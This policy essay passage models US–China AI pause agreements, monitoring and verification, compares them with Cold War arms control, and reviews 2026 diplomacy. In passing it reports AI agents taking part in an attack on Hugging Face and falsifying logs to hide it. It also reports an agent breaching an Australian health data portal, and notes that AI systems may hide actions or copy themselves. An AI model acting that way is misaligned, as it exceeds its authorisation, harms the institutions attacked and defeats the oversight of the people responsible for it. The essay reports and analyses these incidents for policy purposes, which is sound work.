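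Both countries keep building data centres during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but the later a follower abandons the pause, the faster it could close that gap. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

Gan then asks whether each country would still want to comply. He gives each of them the same payoffs:

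| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement depends on monitoring. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other side restarts and both get the racing payoff. Let *d* be the probability of catching the cheater in time. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

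3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *d* must be at least 32%. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and the response window is *w* months, *d* is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Monitoring therefore deters cheating when *m* is at least 0.383/*w*. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

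Other assumptions give other dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

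Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting. This version of the model only extends to 31.8 months, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and, beyond 31.8, it would end before a cheater could draw level.

These dates follow from Gan's assumptions and are not predictions. He acknowledges that he chose some of the values behind the payoffs without evidence, and he assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. He also fixes the follower's window for responding to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrank as computing power grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

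The most doubtful assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But if the leader restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout would then matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead before the leader caught up.

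Deterrence in this model also gives a fearful government little protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the highest level both countries would pay for, inspectors would have less than a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time at the start of the pause. Those odds might satisfy a government that expected its rival to calculate as the model assumes, but not one that thought a single successful breakout would end its independence.

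### Too much danger, or too little

Gan bases the payoffs in his main example on milder dangers than those in his simulation of AI development, where a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. When he uses the simulated risks instead, the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4.

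If AI is less dangerous and a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately. But a pause is then worth less, so at the same monitoring cost the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Progress in safety might therefore make an agreement enforceable at first, but later make it no longer worth the cost of monitoring.

The two motives also conflict over what happens after the pause. According to Gan, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to complete its AI development ends the danger from both, for example by a defensive intervention. If the other country also completes its own, the probability is 79%. The 7% figure therefore depends on the first country being able to stop its rival's programme, which is close to the decisive advantage that some states would sign the agreement to prevent.

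Sharing safety research is a less threatening way to reduce the danger. Gan simulates a race in which the leader alone pauses for 12 months, then both countries continue to completion. The probability of catastrophe is 94% if the follower relies only on its own slower safety research, and 47% if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if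 it did happen, he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the agreement would work between countries that expect each other to cheat:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the chips that already exist.
3. They move all of these chips to data centres that both sides can audit.
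4. They raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and the same rate.

Raising the limit together is mainly a response to the fear of domination, since it would not make a given level of AI safer. Because of the same fear, Plan A restricts not only training but also how fast AI may expand each economy. If AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years.

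Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any period in Gan's table, so his result looks like a serious objection to it. Gan's countries pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while those in Plan A pause at a much higher level of capability. This difference probably makes the problem worse, because Gan assumes that research at the higher level is ten times as fast for the same computing power. Plan A also lets other countries catch up with the leader, and in Gan's model, countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond to a breakout.

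Kokotajlo anticipates the problem and wants the parties to destroy the data centres built after the agreement if it collapses, so that a new race would start with no more computing power than the old one. This would remove the growth that Gan's result depends on, but a government that expelled the inspectors would be very unlikely to destroy its own data centres, so the other side would need a way to disable them. Finke mentions proposals to give the signatories digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any of them could then halt development by withholding its key, but he assumes that no such system will be available.

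In a secret breakout, by contrast, a cheater could use only the chips it had hidden. Gan's formulas can be used to estimate how much this would slow it. The estimate assumes that the two countries are equally advanced and that a breakout is decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. A cheater that could secretly use all its growing computing power would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, but only 3.9 months if it began two years later. If it had hidden 1.5% of its original computing power, could add no more and used all of it for research, it would need about 100 months whenever it began.

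The AI Futures Project also expects about 1.5% of existing chips to stay hidden, and Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to become decisive. If the hidden share were 15%, the figure of 100 months would fall to 32, which is shorter than the planned pause. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions. Better algorithms could also let a cheater do more with the same chips. Gan's argument is therefore strongest against an agreement that lets countries accumulate chips outside the inspectors' reach.

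Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their models. This would reassure governments that fear domination, because nobody could easily build up a secret lead, and it would let outsiders look for dangerous practices. But a commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* fears that someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers. Kokotajlo replies that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asks what would stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly using the restricted knowledge themselves.

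The accident risk from publishing algorithmic advances depends on how much they can achieve without many chips. If the important advances work only at a large scale, inspectors can limit the damage by controlling the chips. If they also work at a small scale, publication could spread the danger to people beyond the reach of any agreement between governments.

The two motives also lead to different schedules. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't found a way to make AI reliably share human values. Astral Codex Ten argues for finishing the work within a decade or two, because hidden programmes will advance, cheaper chips will become harder to monitor, and political tensions may end the agreement. A government that feared accidents might prefer to wait, even if waiting made a breakout more likely.

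### Widening the lead instead

Accident risk can also lead to almost the opposite policy. A leader far enough ahead has time to be careful, so the United States could try to widen its lead, for instance by restricting China's access to chips, and spend the extra time on safety. IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the American lead to gain time. It also wants the United States to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

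Gan estimates what a wider lead could buy. The leader pauses for as long as it can without the follower overtaking it, and uses the time for safety research:

| Situation | Longest pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | None | 80% |
| The leader pauses with its present lead | 12.0 months | 29% |
| It also halves the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.4 months | 24% |
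| It instead halves the rate at which the follower learns from it | 15.2 months | 18% |

Restrictions on chips would mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security at the leader's laboratories would mainly slow what the follower learns from them. Security appears to gain more time in this example, but Gan doesn't ask how difficult or costly each change would be. The table is again based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. If it doesn't, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

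How the leader spends its time matters too. Gan finds that a cap on monthly risk makes the leader's own development safer but raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets a less careful follower catch up.

The main objection is that the follower can't tell whether the leader wants the extra time for safety or for domination. Export controls look much the same in either case. If China feared domination, the United States might have to spend its extra months dealing with theft and sabotage instead of making its systems safer.

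A wider lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control over advanced AI whether they race or cooperate. If the leader's share rises to 60%, the follower gains less from the agreement, and the last month in which cooperation can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. But a wider lead would also lengthen the response window, which helps cooperation. Gan's model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

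The leader could instead bargain with its lead. Plan A argues that China would accept its proposed agreement partly because China is losing the race and would prefer a guaranteed tie. That offer is credible only if the United States is prepared to give up its lead, which a policy of widening the lead is meant to avoid.

Kokotajlo now favours a middle course, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. This would use some of the existing lead for safety without trying to hold China back. The United States would also learn whether its rules worked before asking China to adopt them. But if China refused, the leader in Gan's example would have about a year to find that out before it was overtaken.

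### What inspectors would learn

All the agreements described here depend on inspections, which can be dangerous. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors may need to see how it trains permitted ones. They could also learn how its owner protects it and which parts would be the best targets for sabotage. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

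Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, but we can add a security cost to his example. At the start of the pause, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and cooperation can hold if that cost is no more than 47. If exposing its secrets cost each country more than another 20 per unit, about three quarters of the cost of monitoring, no agreement would be possible even on the first day.

The security risk of verification may turn out to matter more than the expense. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add only 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could easily afford that, but no amount of money would compensate a country for losing its best model to a rival.

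Being inspected is less of a problem for a government that cares only about accidents. It would be glad if its rival copied its safety methods, though it would still want to protect knowledge that made dangerous systems easier to build. A government that fears domination needs to inspect its rival more, but it also has more to lose from being inspected, because a stolen model could cause the shift in power that it signed the agreement to prevent.

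Scher suggests several ways to detect violations while exposing less of a laboratory's legitimate work. An AI could review a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. But the inspectors would have to make sure that every review took place and that nobody had tampered with it. They would also need to trust the AI not to sabotage a system meant to restrain AI. Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden project without giving foreign inspectors access to every legitimate one. Scher points to an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might work less well in a country where exposing a state secret meant prison, so he also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

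Plan A reduces the conflict by making research public, so that inspectors have no secret methods to steal. The trained models and data centres would still need protection. The country with the better methods would also lose more by publishing, so it has the most reason to refuse.

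## What each motive has produced between rivals, from the Cold War to the talks of 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union feared both nuclear accidents and falling behind in nuclear weapons, and they signed agreements about each. Those agreements suggest that fear of accidents may lead rivals to set up hotlines and promise to warn each other, while fear of an imbalance may lead them to limit their weapons. If this holds for AI, governments that worry only about accidents may agree to talk but never to slow down.

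### Hotlines and warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to open a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

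The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 set out when each side had to warn the other. The two governments promised to:

- keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons;
- report at once any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war;
- report at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or interference, that could create such a risk;
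- announce missile tests in advance if the missiles would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country.

In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, near a radar base used to detect Soviet missiles. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been, and American commanders had lost contact with the base, they could have taken it for a Soviet attack. A quick denial from Moscow might have corrected the mistake if they had believed it.

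By the time of the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing one another for years, and some had collided. Under the agreement, the two navies were to keep their distance, signal their intentions, stop staging mock attacks on each other's ships and meet every year to review complaints. The captains had taken the risks deliberately, but the collisions were still accidents, like disasters caused by cutting corners.

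All three agreements left both countries free to build whatever weapons they liked.

### Limits on missiles

The day after the naval agreement, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that did limit weapons, both negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years and capped those on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against such missiles to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

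Limiting missile defences can make a first strike less attractive. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 700 of them. If the attacker has 500 interceptors and each stops one missile, none of the remaining 300 gets through, so the attacker can strike without fear of retaliation. With the treaty's maximum of 200 interceptors, at least 100 missiles get through. A defence too weak to stop a full attack could therefore still be decisive after a first strike. The fear that a superintelligence could design an impenetrable missile defence is a modern version of the same worry.

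The United States needed years to persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea because he thought weapons that saved lives could not cause an arms race.

Satellites also helped, because they could count missile silos without either side having to admit inspectors, and the treaty forbade interference with them. It helped too that the two arsenals had become roughly comparable. An earlier attempt to limit nuclear weapons had failed when only the United States had the bomb. In 1946 it offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority, but wanted inspections in place before it gave up its weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

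An arms limit can also fail to stop a buildup. SALT I restricted launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads.

### The test ban as a mixed case

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. One of its origins was an accident in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Even tests that went as planned spread radioactive material around the world, so each country's tests were a hazard to everyone.

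The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain responded to this common danger by banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which went further than setting up a hotline. Fear of an imbalance also motivated them. The treaty's preamble lists ending the arms race as an aim alongside ending contamination, and the signatories hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop bombs. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

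The three countries could still test underground. The United States wanted up to seven inspections a year to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. So they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

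| Agreement | Main fear | What the parties agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A misunderstanding in a crisis | Open a direct link |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout, and other countries getting the bomb | Stop all tests except those underground |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | An accident mistaken for an attack | Warn each other |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A collision that leads to fighting | Follow rules of conduct at sea |
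| SALT I, 1972 | The other side pulling ahead in missiles | Cap missile launchers |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The loss of the ability to retaliate | Cap missile defences |

### Motive or cost?

Apart from the test ban, these agreements fit the hypothesis, but six agreements between the same few countries are not much of a test. A simpler explanation may be that governments sign the easiest agreements first. A hotline is cheap and reveals no secrets, while a limit on weapons requires both sides to give something up and needs reliable verification. The SALT negotiations produced the Accidents Measures Agreement eight months before they produced any limits. If this explanation is right, we should expect rivals in AI to begin with a hotline whatever they fear most.

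The test ban suggests that the cases are better divided by whether accurate information could remove the danger. In most of the accidents that worried the superpowers, it could, because the danger was that one side would misunderstand what had happened. But information could not prevent fallout, so the only remedy was to stop the tests that caused it. The governments could accept that because they could continue testing underground.

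Loss of control of AI is more like fallout in this respect. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a dangerous system, a message to Washington would prevent the Americans from mistaking it for an attack, but it would not bring the system back under control. The accident argument therefore calls for a limit on development. Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the danger from fallout while the competition went on much as before, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Rivals might agree to ban a practice that is dangerous and not very useful, such as testing hacking agents on a network that isn't properly closed off. But the danger that most worries advocates of restraint comes from capability itself, which is what the rivals are competing for.

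### Where nuclear accidents are a poor guide to AI

The superpowers could usually make their nuclear weapons safer without falling behind in the arms race. For example, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without a code doesn't make the warhead less powerful. In the models of AI races, however, safety puts a developer at a disadvantage because it slows the developer down.

Armed forces also own nuclear weapons, count them and usually know when they have lost one. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and a government may know less about it than the company does. Even the company may not know what its systems have done. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, relayed reports that those agents had also tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. Unlike a lost bomb,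 an AI system may be able to hide its actions or copy itself.

Reporting an accident is also harder for AI developers. When the United States told the Soviet Union about a missile test, it revealed little about how the missile worked. A full account of how an AI system escaped its controls would reveal something about the system's abilities and the weaknesses of the laboratory that built it. A government that feared a rival gaining a decisive advantage might prefer to say nothing.

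In one respect, the comparison with nuclear weapons may make restraint look harder than it is. No nuclear accident ever destroyed a city, so leaders could keep treating accidents as a smaller problem than the balance of forces. A serious, visible AI accident might change governments' priorities faster than any nuclear accident did.

### What the main players wanted in 2026

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* combines the two motives by arguing for pacing AI progress while aiming to keep a lead over China. The essay proposes independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

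The two aims are compatible for a limited time. Epoch AI estimated that China lags by seven months on average. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would last 14 months; at three-quarters speed, it would last 28. It would last longer if Chinese companies depend on American models for part of their progress, and less time if the real gap is narrower than Epoch's average. Once the lead was gone, America could keep to the slower pace only if China also slowed down or Americans stopped caring about being ahead. The plan therefore depends on global cooperation, which is the step an American company can influence least.

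The White House Accord of 29 September is weaker. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the Associated Press reported that the companies would adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures address the fear of accidents, since controls and auditors may catch mistakes. But the accord is voluntary, and nothing in it would reassure a foreign government that fears American dominance.

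Donald Trump's own statements are mostly about staying ahead. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general, including today's systems.

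His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the clearest case for a lead. He argued that America's best protection against foreign AI was for its own laboratories to stay well ahead, because "they are our shield against SI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He had cyberattacks in mind, and the argument is reasonable for those, because a company with a better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. It doesn't work for accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were American and a larger American lead would not have stopped them.

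Some Americans want much more restraint. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang's earlier proposal was mainly about domination, so his essay on loss of control suggests that the same person can find both arguments persuasive.

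The Chinese government talks more about safety. Xi Jinping told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he said in November that they should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

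Beijing also objects to American dominance and to American restrictions on chips. In a speech in July, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has encouraged developing countries to use open-source AI. A country that is behind has good reason to favour both international rules and open technology, because rules might slow the leader and open technology helps everyone else catch up. Xi's words about human control may be sincere, but he gives up little by saying them, so they are weak evidence of how much progress China would sacrifice for safety.

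Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a more modest proposal in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), calling for practical cooperation on safety alongside competition. The superpowers did something similar in 1971, when they agreed on what to do about accidents while still arguing about missiles.

### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

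A company that leads the industry may have selfish reasons to ask everyone to slow down. Rules often cost a large company and a small one about the same amount. A $20 million annual audit is 0.04% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. The leaders could also help write the rules. When competitors agree to hold back production, competition authorities normally treat them as a cartel.

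Part of the reply is that an argument can be right even if the person making it benefits. A better reply is that the effect on incumbents depends on how the pacing works. Suppose the leader is six months ahead:

- If everyone slows to half speed, the second company needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long.
- If a rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present level, the second company can catch up at full speed in six months, and the advantage disappears.

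A cap on capability therefore hurts the leader more than its competitors, at least until they reach the cap. Legislators could also exempt developers far below the frontier, and have a public authority set the limit so that companies don't have to agree on it privately.

These replies answer the objection to a well-designed cap, but not to a system in which the leading laboratories set a common speed among themselves, which is closer to what an industry can do without legislation. No design removes the tradeoff between safety and competition. More laboratories usually make a race more dangerous, so a rule that helped newcomers reach the frontier would work against safety, while one that kept them out would leave a few companies with a great deal of power.

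Governments can make the same complaint about each other. China objected in 1963 that the test ban was an attempt by countries that already had the bomb to stop others from getting it. It could object in much the same words if the United States proposed that both countries slow down by the same proportion. China could more easily accept a cap that let it catch up, but that would require Washington to give up the lead that Amodei, Bessent and Trump all want to keep.

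### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the teams didn't match, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration.

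Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post reported. The two leaders signed nothing on AI at that meeting, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The September summit in Washington produced more. The White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration was willing to exchange information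 about the danger but not to accept joint authority over development.

People have compared the channel between the U.S. and China to the Cold War hotline of 1963, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It resembles the hotline more than the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, because neither government has said which incidents it would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

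An agent that quietly entered a Chinese government network and did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Yet Chinese officials might well take it for American espionage, a misunderstanding that a hotline can clear up. In a similar case, Australia, an American ally, found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A lower threshold would cover more of these cases but require each government to reveal more.

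Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The Cold War agreements didn't need this step, because the armed forces already reported to the governments that signed. Without those reports, Washington could promise in good faith to warn Beijing and still have nothing to pass on.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they were establishing the direct channel. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his prepared remarks did not make clear whether it was working yet.

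Sharing methods for testing models could prevent some accidents, while a hotline would only limit the misunderstandings that follow them. Each developer would still decide for itself how fast to develop AI and what to do with a bad test result.

Six days after the speech, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. So the Treasury, which led the talks on incidents, also helped to widen America's lead. The two policies are compatible, but China could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to manage accidents while keeping its advantage. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule.

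Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

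Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An automatic system that shot down incoming drones might break the first rule but comply with the second. A person could also be involved in name only if commanders came to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned they might.

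The understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable AI can become. It mainly addresses the danger that a malfunction or a hasty automated decision starts a war, and it requires neither country to give up much. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was similar in these respects. Unlike the understanding, however, it had written rules, and the two navies met every year to discuss violations.

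It is unclear what Trump wants beyond this. On the day he rejected international regulation at the APEC summit, Fox News reported that he had said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which would be consistent with both statements.

None of the three summits of 2026 produced a published limit on how fast either country may develop AI or how capable its systems may become. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

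Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when neither had much hope of getting far ahead of the other. In 2026, fear of an imbalance was leading Washington to restrict chips and Beijing to build its own, and each could still hope to succeed.
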